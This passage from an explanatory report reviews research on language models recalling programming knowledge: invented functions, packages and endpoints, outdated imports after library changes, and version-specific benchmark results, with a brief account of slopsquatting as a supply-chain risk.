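| R | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38 | Claude Opus 4.5, 36; Gemini 3 Flash, 28 |

Most of these scores are far higher than the same models' scores across all domains. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall index of about 13 at the time, but scored 50 or more in Python, JavaScript and Go. Either the models know programming languages better than law or medicine, or the programming questions are easier, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

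The models' ranking varies by language. Gemini 3 Pro scored 22 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5 in Python but 6 points higher in JavaScript. A model's reputation for knowing one language is therefore weak evidence of how well it knows another, even when both are popular.

Scores had risen a lot by the time of the Julia forum discussion, later in 2026 but before version 1.1. The best Claude Opus model scored 80 in Julia and 79 in Python, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 in Julia and 89 in Python. These nearly equal scores are surprising because Julia has far fewer users than Python. Forum members noticed, however, that the leading models as a group did much better in Python. Both results would fit the usual effect of frequency if Anthropic had trained its models on unusually large amounts of Julia code, as one member suspects, but nobody outside the company can check.

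Java is the clearest case of a score that depends on the questions. One member noted that the highest Java score was only 48, although Java is among the most widely used languages. Another looked at ten of the public Java questions and found that five asked for a count of things in a particular version. One asks how many distinct contexts in Java SE 22 allow a lambda expression, a kind of unnamed function. Java's documentation describes these contexts, but few texts are likely to state the total, so a model can know every context and still give the wrong number.

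A lower score in Java than in Julia therefore doesn't mean models know Java less well. Comparing models within one language is safer than comparing languages. Ten questions are also a small sample, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the public set is too small for reliable results on single topics.

One forum member called the index pointless for programmers because coding tools can look things up. Another replied that a developer who knows a language well spends less time on documentation and is less likely to rebuild something that already exists. Artificial Analysis argues that such scores also matter because a model needs some knowledge to search well. In its example, a model asked about MCP might search for "Multi Client Persistence" if it doesn't know that the letters stand for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

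### Engineering values, version numbers and codes

AA-Omniscience also includes questions about facts that engineers and doctors look up in references. One asks for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal (the total heat released by burning a ton of it), in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. Jackson and colleagues use this question to illustrate their grades.

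| Answer | Grade |
| --- | --- |
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table" | Not attempted |

The wrong answer is the most dangerous of the four. It is off by 13%, but it has the right unit and number of decimal places, so an engineer would have no reason to suspect it. A calculation with the wrong heating value also runs without an error message, unlike a call to an invented function. The vaguer answer, 25, is much more useful, although it earns no credit for accuracy.

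The grading instructions accept a quantity that is correct to the last significant figure, but they require identifiers such as sections and version numbers to match exactly. In one example, the question is which version of NumPy first accepted an empty list for a certain argument. The right answer is 1.5.0, and the grader must mark 1.5 as incorrect. Many programmers would accept 1.5, so strict grading can make a model look worse than it is.

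Medical billing codes are a better reason for the strictness. In ICD-10-CM, the classification of diagnoses that American hospitals use for billing, E11.9 stands for type 2 diabetes without complications and E10.9 for type 1. A model that has learned how the table is organized can produce a correctly formatted code from the right chapter for the wrong disease. This error resembles the nonexistent API name that follows the convention, but the wrong code often does exist, so checking that it is valid won't reveal the mistake. The reversed question is probably a problem here too, because a coder usually starts from a diagnosis and needs the code, whereas the table and much of the text that quotes it put the code first.

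Telecommunications standards are also difficult because the correct value of a parameter can change between versions, as with the `mode` argument in Python. 3GPP, the organization that sets 4G and 5G standards, publishes them in numbered releases. AA-Omniscience tries to avoid this problem by putting the version in the question. An engineer who leaves the version out may get an outdated value from an earlier release.

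## Code and package names written from memory

Code is easier to grade than a prose answer because a program can compare each call with the function's real signature and look up each package in a public index. Researchers have applied both checks to code that models wrote from memory, without documentation or search.

### Common and rare cloud functions

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, built CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks that call functions of two cloud services, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Each task is an unfinished program that imports a library, connects to the service and describes the next step in a comment. After the comment "Add a user to an IAM group", for example, the model has to write a call to `add_user_to_group`. Other comments match the function name less closely,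 such as "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment" for `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

Instead of running the real functions, Jain and colleagues tested each call on a stub, a dummy function that takes the same arguments and does nothing. They counted a call as valid if the stub accepted it. A stub for `os.makedirs` would accept `makedirs("logs", exist_ok=True)` and reject `makedirs(path="logs")`. A stub checks which arguments a call passes but ignores their values, so it would also accept `makedirs("logs", mode="private")`, which fails in practice.

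They also counted how often each function's name appears in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of source code, using only files that deal with AWS or Azure. A low-frequency function appears at most ten times and a high-frequency one more than 100 times. These are the shares of calls that were valid when the models had no documentation, next to the models' scores on HumanEval, a test of general programming problems.

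| Model | HumanEval | High frequency | Medium frequency | Low frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 90.20% | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder, 33 billion parameters | 52.45% | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion | 44.15% | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 31.44% | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |
| CodeGemma, 2 billion | 27.28% | 79.51% | 26.67% | 4.49% |

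GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 192 of the 205 tasks with common functions, but for 103 of the 267 tasks with rare ones. CodeGemma solved less than a third as many HumanEval problems as GPT-4o, yet it came within about 14 percentage points of GPT-4o on common functions. Even a small model apparently stores the calls that appear often in public code.

StarCoder2 was trained on The Stack v2, so the counts describe its own training data. The larger version got a quarter of the calls right for functions that occur at most ten times in that data. Models rarely learn a fact from so few exposures, so some of these correct calls are probably guesses based on the comment, which often contains most of the words in the function's name.

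GPT-4o averaged 66% over all 622 tasks. Jain and colleagues deliberately included many rare functions, which programmers call much less often than common ones, so a typical call would fail less often than this average implies.

The results are also old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and GPT-5.5 rarely invented a name in Cipollone and colleagues' test. Models probably still do worse on rare functions than on common ones, since GPT-5 was much worse at recalling facts from obscure Wikipedia pages than from popular ones.

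### What goes wrong in a call

Jain and colleagues sorted the invalid calls into three kinds. The examples in this table come from CodeGemma 7B, and the counts cover GPT-4o's 164 failures on low-frequency functions.

| Error | Example | GPT-4o's failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The function doesn't exist | `get_latest_upgrade_details` instead of `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress` | 87 (53%) |
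| The function is right, but the arguments are wrong | `complete_lifecycle_action` with `LifecycleHookToken` instead of `LifecycleActionToken` | 55 (34%) |
| The function exists but does something else | `get_application_health` instead of `get_deployed_application_health` | 22 (13%) |

The proportions were similar for the largest model from each of the other four families, with 53% to 59% of invalid calls going to functions that don't exist. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) defines code hallucination more broadly, also counting invented libraries and values of the wrong data type. It excludes syntax errors, which it compares to grammar mistakes, because they break the rules of the language without misrepresenting a library.

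An invented function or argument causes an error only when its line runs, and a line that handles a rare case may not run for months. Mistakenly calling a real function, such as `get_application_health`, is more troublesome because the call can return a plausible report on a whole application when the programmer wanted only the part on one machine.

### Requests to web services

Programs often use online services without a ready-made library, by sending requests to web addresses. An endpoint is the combination of an address and a method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it. A request can carry arguments in the address, query string, headers and body, so there is more to remember than for an ordinary function call.

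*Benchmarking LLMs in Web API Integration Tasks* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) contains one task for each of the 395 endpoints of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the tasks from the official specifications, and the researchers checked each by hand and corrected 58. One task asks for a new calendar called "Example Calendar" in the Los Angeles time zone. Google's field for a calendar's name is `summary`, which someone guessing from convention would probably get wrong.

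The models wrote JavaScript, which the researchers ran in an environment that intercepted each request before it reached the internet. A request was correct only if its method, address, arguments and argument values matched the expected ones. The model wrote the whole request in one version of the test and added the arguments to an endpoint given in the prompt in the other.

| | GPT-4o | Code Llama, 70 billion parameters | StarCoder2, 15 billion |
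| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole request correct | 60% | 30% | 26% |
| Right address (of requests that ran) | 78% | 72% | 60% |
| Address not in the specification (of requests that ran) | 9% | 15% | 22% |
| Request correct, endpoint in the prompt | 77% | 40% | 25% |
| Arguments the endpoint doesn't accept, endpoint in the prompt | 5% | 9% | 14% |

Code Llama found the right address almost as often as GPT-4o but got half as many whole requests right, so wrong arguments accounted for a large share of the open models' errors. Each model did well on some of the four services and poorly on others, which Maninger and colleagues attribute to how often each service appears in the model's training data.

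Some of the scores don't measure recall. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B got no whole requests right because it didn't continue the unfinished line of code properly. With the endpoint in the prompt, it got 37% right, close to the best open model's score.

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues reran their tests in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026). GPT-4o scored 58% on whole requests, almost the same as before, but its score with the endpoint in the prompt fell from 77% to 59%, below the 63% of the smaller GPT-4o mini. They call the deviations from the first study small and attribute them to minor changes in the prompt and the software. But 18 points is a large change for one model on the same tasks, which suggests treating any single score from this test with caution.

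They also added 28 tasks from real programs on GitHub, covering 11 services. The open models that produced runnable code got 47% of these requests entirely right on average, compared with 13% of the original tasks. Maninger and colleagues think the models did better because real programs mostly use popular services in common ways, which models have seen in training. The surrounding code in each file may also have helped. The models still invented endpoints about as often as before, 29% compared with 31%.

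When the prompt included the endpoint, models invented arguments in 39% of the original tasks and 20% of the real ones. Maninger and colleagues suggest that a model writing the whole request can choose an endpoint it has stored, even if it is the wrong one for the task, whereas a model given an unfamiliar endpoint has to guess the arguments. If that is right, a programmer who supplies an unusual endpoint can't rely on the model to fill in the arguments correctly. The newest model in both studies is GPT-4o, so they describe the same generation of models as CloudAPIBench.

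### Listing the methods of Java classes

Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models*, designed AutoAPIEval, a test that needs only a library's documentation. They used it to test ChatGPT and two open code models, MagiCoder and DeepSeek Coder, on the standard library of Java 8, which has 2,397 classes. For each class, the model had to list at most five useful methods with their return types and parameters, excluding inherited ones. Between 58.1% and 84.1% of the listed methods were wrong, and ChatGPT hallucinated less than the other two models.

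These rates are surprisingly high for a library that public code uses so often. The grading is strict, since a wrong return type makes the whole entry wrong. Many Java classes, such as most exceptions, also define few methods of their own, so a model that tries to list five has to invent some or include inherited ones. Even with the correct methods in the prompt, the models got at least 27.9% of their entries wrong, so many of the errors come from failing to follow the instructions.

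Each model then had to write a complete program for every method it had listed correctly. Between 39.4% and 54.4% of these programs failed. Some never called the method, and the others didn't compile or crashed when they ran. A model that can state a signature correctly may therefore still be unable to use the method. Wu and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound on the error rate, because they didn't test whether the programs that ran also did the right thing.

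Low confidence was a useful warning sign in both this study and CloudAPIBench. Jain and colleagues scored each call by the lowest probability the model gave to any token of the function's name, and found that calls with higher scores were much more likely to be valid. Wu and colleagues built classifiers from features such as a method's popularity and the model's confidence. For MagiCoder, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.96 at spotting wrong methods and about 0.8 at spotting programs that fail. A coding tool could use such a signal to look up the documentation or mark a call as a guess, but an ordinary chat answer doesn't show it.

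### Valid calls that are still wrong

A specification lists the calls a system allows, but not which ones a programmer needs. Of the GPT-4o requests that ran in the first web study, 78% went to the right address, 9% to an address that doesn't exist, and 13% to a real address that was wrong for the task. Maninger and colleagues could detect the wrong but real addresses because they had the correct request for every task. A programmer who only checked addresses against the specification would have accepted them.

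Models still make valid but wrong calls when invalid ones are blocked. In the 2026 study, a program blocked every token that would have taken an open model's output outside the specification. This eliminated invented addresses and arguments, and the share of entirely correct requests roughly tripled on average from 13%, so more than half were apparently still wrong. Valid but wrong calls probably make up a growing share of all errors as newer models invent fewer names.

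Mistakes about what a function does are even harder to detect. For example, a programmer who wants all three directories to be private might write `os.makedirs("a/b/c", mode=0o700)`, but newer versions of Python make only `c` private. A stub would accept this call, and neither CloudAPIBench nor AutoAPIEval would record an error. The web tests compare argument values but don't check what the program does with the service's reply, so they would miss a similar mistake there.

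### Packages that don't exist

Python programmers usually install libraries from PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. These are package registries, public indexes from which a command such as `pip install` fetches a package by name. Anyone can add a package to them, which makes an invented package name more dangerous than an invented function.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. The researchers gave 16 models two sets of prompts, one from popular Stack Overflow questions and one that Llama 2 wrote from the descriptions of widely used packages, and collected 576,000 answers. Only 7% of the answers contained an install command, so they also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages the original task needed. They checked every name against lists of packages from PyPI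 and npm.

Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were not on the lists, and these invented names included 205,474 different ones. On average, OpenAI's GPT models invented 5.2% of names and the open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The models invented names somewhat less often in Python (15.8%) than in JavaScript (21.3%).

Spracklen and colleagues call these rates a lower bound, because an attacker might already have registered some of the invented names. But looking names up in a registry can also count real names as invented. Python's `os` and `math` modules come with the language and aren't on PyPI, so a model that lists them as requirements appears to have made them up. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that counting such modules as invented raised the average Python hallucination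 rate of eight small models from 24.7% to 32.3%. Spracklen and colleagues compared names only with the registries' lists, so their Python rates are probably somewhat too high.

The name in an import statement can also differ from the name of the package. For example, the correct line `import yaml` uses a package called PyYAML. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) stopped counting such imports as invented packages. This removed between 144 and 207 errors per model, more than any other correction in the paper.

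### Package names from newer models

In April 2026, Churilov ran Spracklen and colleagues' prompts on five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. His first results, published in May, gave rates of invented package names between 4.6% and 6.1%. For a revised version in November, he checked every name against the live registries twice, at least 12 hours apart, and compared the date of each existing package with the date of the answer that named it. He still counted a package as invented if it appeared only after the answer. The corrected rates are about a fifth lower.

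| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

The best of the five matches GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with public weights, does about as well as the commercial models, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among leading ones. Python is now the harder language for every model. Churilov suggests that Python's mixed naming styles, and the differences between its import and package names, give models more ways to build a plausible wrong name.

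The share of answers that contain an invented package may matter more to users than the share of package names that are invented. For Python, 3.9% to 5.9% of answers contained one. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, but it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of all prompts, and an empty answer can't contain an invented name.

These rates barely moved while recall on other tests improved greatly, which is odd, but the comparison is rough for several reasons. Churilov extracted names from install commands and import statements, whereas most of the 2024 names came from asking the models directly. He ran both Claude models without extended thinking and GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning, and thinking helps models recall obscure facts. None of the five models is among the strongest as of December 2026. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them,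 which would make the rates look better than they are.

Small models, which people can run on their own computers, do much worse. Djire and colleagues asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. These are the results for four of the models, after the correction for built-in modules.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
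| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4% | 7.6% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1% | 14.6% | 28.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 40.4% | 49.0% | 63.1% |

Ruby and Rust were usually the hardest. In the families with two sizes, the larger model's rate of invented names was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller one's, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse than the smaller Mistral and Gemma models. Answer length also mattered. Qwen 2.5 1.5B invented 47.9% of all the names it gave but averaged 30.0% per prompt, because its longer lists tended to contain a higher share of invented names.

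The rate also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into the prompts, it rose by up to 45 percentage points, and for Ruby it reached 81% to 95%. These prompts were deliberately adversarial, but a model might also accept a wrong name from a programmer who misremembers it.

### The same invented names again

A programmer who checks a package name by asking the model again will often get the same invented name. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Restricting the models to likely tokens didn't help, so for many prompts the invented name is the most likely continuation.

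Asking a model whether a package exists works better. Three of four models were right more than 75% of the time when asked "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" about names from their own answers. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. These results fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that judging a statement is easier than producing a true one, but an error rate of up to a quarter is still too high to rely on.

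In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names came from only one model each. Churilov found 104 names that all five models in his study invented, and 54 of them differ by one character from the name of a real package. Others seem to come from conventions. For example, four look like package names but refer to modules that exist only inside the main package of Ember, a JavaScript framework. Churilov also suspects that the models share errors because they learned from the same tutorials, which refer to packages by informal names.

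### Registering an invented name

An attacker can ask models for code, collect the names of packages that don't exist, and publish malware under one of them. Anyone who later gets the same name from a model and installs the package runs the attacker's code. Looking up the name in the registry no longer helps, because the package now exists. The security researcher Bar Lanyado documented such attacks in 2023. They are usually called "slopsquatting", a term Seth Larson coined in April 2025 during a conversation about registry logs, according to the blog post *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). Those logs record requests for missing packages, so they could reveal which invented names people try to install.

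Of 2,282 package names that Churilov's models had invented, someone registered 25 within about six months. One of the 25 carried malware, and npm removed it. He didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers and defenders also register such names to keep them out of attackers' hands. His list of the 104 names that all five models had invented became public by accident, but people registered only one of them. With so few registrations, the study could have detected only a large effect of publication.

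At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the test, but the registries had since removed it.

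## Libraries that changed after the training data was collected

Unlike invented names, many wrong answers were correct in an earlier release, because maintainers rename functions, move classes and change defaults. If a change comes after the knowledge cutoff, the training data contains only the old form. Data that ends in 2024, for example, doesn't include the `parent_mode` argument of `os.makedirs`. If the change is older, the data contains both forms, as it does for the same function's `mode` argument, whose behavior changed in Python 3.7. Most of the evidence concerns older changes, and it suggests that a later cutoff reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

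### Why a model holds a mixture of versions

Old usage stays in public code for years. PyTorch, for example, once had a function called `torch.gels` that solved least-squares problems. In August 2019 its maintainers deprecated `torch.gels` (advised against using it and planned to remove it) in favor of `torch.lstsq`, and in June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Code from 2018, 2020 and 2022 can therefore contain three names for the same operation.

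Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of old and new names from eight Python libraries and searched public code for them. They found 19,103 functions that used a new name and 9,022 that used an old one. They also cite an earlier study in which developers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls.

Code seldom indicates which library release it was written for. A Python project usually lists its library versions in a separate file, `requirements.txt`, but a snippet in a tutorial or forum answer has no such file. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 `requirements.txt` files from GitHub and found that many projects depend on releases several years old.

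If the text before a call gives no hint of the version, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives each form a probability equal to its share of the training text. With the counts above, that is 32% (9,022 of 28,125) for the old names and 68% for the new ones. A model that always picks the most likely continuation would write the new name every time, while one that samples from these probabilities would write the old name about one time in three.

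Soon after a library changes, the training data still contains more uses of the old form than the new one. If it contains 5,000 uses of the old form and 250 of the new one, the new form gets a probability of less than 5%. The model would nearly always give the outdated answer, even though the change came before its cutoff.

### Deprecated functions in code completion

Real code contains hints about its version, and models respond to them. Wang and colleagues cut off each of the 28,125 functions just before the line with the old or new call and had seven models, ranging from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-3.5, write the next line. The models called either the old or the new function in only 9% to 23% of cases, and 25% to 38% of those calls were to the deprecated one.

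| Model | Deprecated calls, code that used the old function | Deprecated calls, code that used the new function | All code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen, 6 billion | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The last column depends heavily on the mix of code in the test. About a third of the functions were outdated, so a model that always matched the original programmer's choice would have scored nearly 30%. The middle column is more informative. When the surrounding code was already up to date, the models still wrote the deprecated function in 9% to 18% of cases.

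Wang and colleagues tested whether the surrounding code determines if a model uses the old or new name. The variable and function names around old and new calls had an average overlap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also calculated the probability that each of the six open models gave to both names, and found that the old name was more likely in outdated code and the new name was more likely in up-to-date code. The context therefore works as an unofficial version label, which helps a programmer whose project is staying on an old release but is a problem for someone trying to modernize the same code.

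The models should then do worst when the old and new functions appear in similar code, and to some extent they did. PyTorch moved many functions from `torch` to `torch.linalg` without changing their arguments, and 50% to 70% of the models' PyTorch calls were deprecated. The rate was below 20% for NumPy and scikit-learn, where the overlap was about 0.06. But the pattern is loose, since the plotting library Seaborn had the lowest overlap and a rate of 20% to 60%. Some libraries also contributed fewer than 200 functions to the test.

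A list of replacements makes the error easy to correct. Wang and colleagues had a program detect a deprecated name, substitute the new one and let the model rewrite the arguments. This removed more than 85% of the deprecated calls for every open model. Compiling the list from release notes took the researchers about three working days for these eight libraries.

### Writing code for a stated version

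Many projects need code for a particular library release, which may be old. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) wrote 328 short Python tasks that each specify a library version, covering 26 libraries and releases from 2014 to 2023. They ran every answer against hidden tests with that version installed. Most of the releases fall within the models' training period, so the benchmark mainly measures whether a model can pick the right version of an interface it has probably seen in training.

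One task is to draw a violin plot in seaborn 0.13.0 with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5. GPT-4o mini wrote `bw=1.5`, but that release had deprecated `bw` in favor of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Knowledge of a later release can also lead to wrong code. Another task, for PyTorch 1.9.0, is to compute the logarithm of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The function `torch.special.log_ndtr` does this, but PyTorch only added it in version 1.11, so a correct answer has to use another library.

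The leading models of early 2025 solved about half of the tasks in one attempt. OpenAI's o1 scored 51.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.8%, while Llama 3.1 scored 30.2%. Some of the failures were probably ordinary programming mistakes. Asking the models to reason step by step had no consistent effect and lowered o1's score by 10 points.

Feedback helped much more. When a model failed, Misra and colleagues showed it the error from a small visible test and let it try again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 65.9%, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 44.2% to 68.0%. Part of this gain comes from information in the error messages. In the seaborn example, the message includes the names of the two arguments the model should have used, so a correct second attempt doesn't show that the model had stored them.

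These scores are old as of December 2026. The benchmark's results page, also titled *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026), lists no models released in 2026, and o1 still has the best score for a single attempt. The best score with the right documentation in the prompt is 59.4%, from Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Stating the version to newer models

One task in LibEvoBench, a test by Cipollone and colleagues, uses code from GitHub projects that specify a library version. The model has to fill in a missing function call, given a description that doesn't name the function. GPT-5.5 was tested both with and without a comment stating the required version.

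| Library | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Changed functions, version stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch | 90.4% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| NumPy | 88.0% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| SciPy | 95.4% | 90.1% | 89.8% |

GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on functions that had changed, and stating the version made no difference beyond the margin of error of 2 to 3 points. The same was true of the other model families. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the models have little version-specific knowledge to draw on when told the version. Another possible reason, suggested by the results on deprecated functions, is that the surrounding code already shows roughly which release the project uses.

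On all tasks, scores on unchanged functions stayed level across releases, while scores on changed functions fell with newer releases. Cipollone and colleagues found that closeness to the knowledge cutoff doesn't explain the decline. The amount of text about each release could explain it, because newer releases have had less time to accumulate code and tutorials. The decline was about equally steep for Qwen3.5 models with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters, although the larger models scored higher throughout. The gap between changed and unchanged functions is narrower in newer generations of models. It grew at the same rate whether or not models reasoned before answering.

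Cipollone and colleagues also checked whether each wrong answer was correct for another release, and called those that were anachronistic. Anachronistic function names were very rare. They were at most 0.5% of GPT-5.5's answers when it had to name a changed function from its description. Anachronistic parameters were more common. When GPT-5.5 wrote signatures that had changed between releases, 4% to 6% of the parameters belonged to a different release, and for GPT-5.1 the figure reached 12% on PyTorch.

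The low rate for names seems to conflict with the frequent use of deprecated functions in the earlier study. The models are newer, but the definitions also differ. In LibEvoBench, a deprecated function that still has a documentation page apparently counts as existing, so choosing it would be recorded as picking the wrong function. Cipollone and colleagues also say that the models tend to fall back on common functions that work in most releases. That code runs, so a coding assistant that looks up documentation only when it notices a problem would not look it up.

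### A class that moved

LangChain is a Python framework for building applications on top of language models. Its `ChatOpenAI` class, which connects a program to OpenAI's chat models, has moved from the main package to a separate one. A programmer with a current installation might ask three models how to connect to OpenAI and get three different import lines.

| Import line | Current release | Earlier releases | Verdict |
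| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `from langchain_openai import ChatOpenAI` | Works | Fails before the separate package existed | Correct |
| `from langchain.chat_models import ChatOpenAI` | Fails | Worked | Outdated |
| `from openai import OpenAIGym` | Fails | Never worked | Invented |

Both wrong lines stop the program at the import, so running the code doesn't distinguish them, but you can tell them apart by checking the indexes of earlier releases. The path `langchain.chat_models` appears in older LangChain releases, whereas no release of OpenAI's library has contained `OpenAIGym`.

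The programmer can fix the outdated line by changing the path or installing an older release, but the invented class has no correct path, so any code that depends on it needs a new design. The old path is a correctly recalled fact that has gone out of date, and a newer training cutoff or a current manual page could correct it. `OpenAIGym` is a guess based on how such names usually look.

When a model imports a real class from a path that no release ever used, it has recalled the name and guessed the location. A test that checks only the current index doesn't distinguish this error from an outdated import or a wholly invented one, and may count all three as hallucinations.

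### Import errors in fast-changing frameworks

The two wrong lines come from Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*. They had models, including Mistral and DeepSeek, write 100 Python programs based on real projects that use LangChain, AutoGen or CrewAI. Two people then checked the imports in each file against the official documentation and found 228 errors across 84 of the files.

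| Error | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong path for something that exists | 93 | 40.8% |
| Missing import | 79 | 34.6% |
| Invented library, module or class | 28 | 12.3% |
| Deprecated import | 17 | 7.5% |
| Unused import | 11 | 4.8% |

Wrong paths were more than three times as common as inventions. Majdoub and colleagues attribute the wrong paths mainly to frequent reorganization of the frameworks, but don't report how many had been right in an earlier release. Missing imports may have little to do with versions, since a model can omit an import line for any library.

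The researchers chose these frameworks because they change fast, so the 84% is weak evidence about stable libraries. It also overstates the problem for stronger models. On a later set of 300 tasks, again from fast-changing frameworks, GPT-5 made 168 errors, or about 0.6 per file, compared with 2.3 per file in the first set. Newer models still make the same kind of mistake. GPT-5.2, with a cutoff of August 2025, wrote a short LangChain program with three imports that didn't match the current release. For example, it tried to import `PyPDFLoader`, a PDF reader, from the package that used to contain it.

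Majdoub and colleagues also built a system to reduce these errors. It works out which libraries a task needs, searches for their official documentation and extracts the import lines and short examples. The model then writes the program from this material, and the system compiles it, checks the imports and sends any problems back for correction. Across five models, the reduction in errors ranged from 38.1% for GPT-5 to 54.6% for Mistral.

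| Error | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the system | Mistral alone | Mistral with the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong path | 35 | 31 | 89 | 38 |
| Deprecated import | 49 | 31 | 102 | 40 |
| Invented library | 28 | 11 | 20 | 13 |
| Missing import | 29 | 22 | 38 | 28 |
| Unused import | 27 | 9 | 53 | 18 |
| Total | 168 | 104 | 302 | 137 |

For GPT-5, 18 of the 64 errors that disappeared were unused imports, which do little harm, and the number of wrong paths barely changed. An import from an old path could count as either a wrong path or a deprecated import, so the split between those two rows is probably unreliable. The share of GPT-5's files that compiled and used their libraries correctly rose from 81% to 85%, a smaller improvement than you would expect from the error counts.

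Most of the benefit came from the documentation. With DeepSeek-V3, the full system made 114 errors, compared with 177 without the documentation search and 196 for the model alone. However, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLMs Lag Behind* that models sometimes keep to the old usage even with the new page in the prompt.

### Changes that raise no error

An import from an old path fails immediately, so the programmer notices the change. Other changes leave the old call working but alter its result. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. After an upgrade, a program may print a priority level as `3` instead of `Priority.HIGH`. Python's `sum()` now adds decimal numbers more accurately, so its totals may no longer match those already stored in a ledger. The change to `mode` in `os.makedirs` is also of this kind.

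Chen and colleagues tested how well ordinary checks catch such errors. They built 73 tasks around documented changes in Python, the JavaScript runtime Node.js and the database SQLite. In each task, a model must repair a small program so that it still meets its original requirement after an upgrade. A check that used only typical inputs accepted 41% of the possible wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen by reading the release note, cut this to 6.5%.

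In that part of the study, the models assembled their repairs from prepared code fragments, so the percentages depend on which fragments the researchers included. When models wrote whole programs instead, GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, made few mistakes, but they were hard to detect. Among its wrong programs that ran without errors, 71% passed the check with typical inputs and 48% passed with the unusual input added. A programmer who asks a model about a changed function and tests the answer only on an everyday case may therefore not notice a mistake.

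### The version numbers that models write

Models also state versions when they list the libraries a program needs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. The models had to write a version number in a comment beside each import in one setting and produce a `requirements.txt` file in the other. The researchers checked the versions against a public database of security vulnerabilities. When a model gave no version, they used the library's latest release as of February 2026.

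| Model | Libraries given a version, comments | Tasks with a known vulnerability, comments | Libraries given a version, file | Tasks with a known vulnerability, file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.18% | 46.20% | 6.45% | 28.10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.43% | 50.50% | 15.45% | 33.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.26% | 50.70% | 8.48% | 30.60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.89% | 55.70% | 45.91% | 35.60% |
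| Llama 4 Scout | 57.92% | 51.70% | 7.69% | 21.80% |

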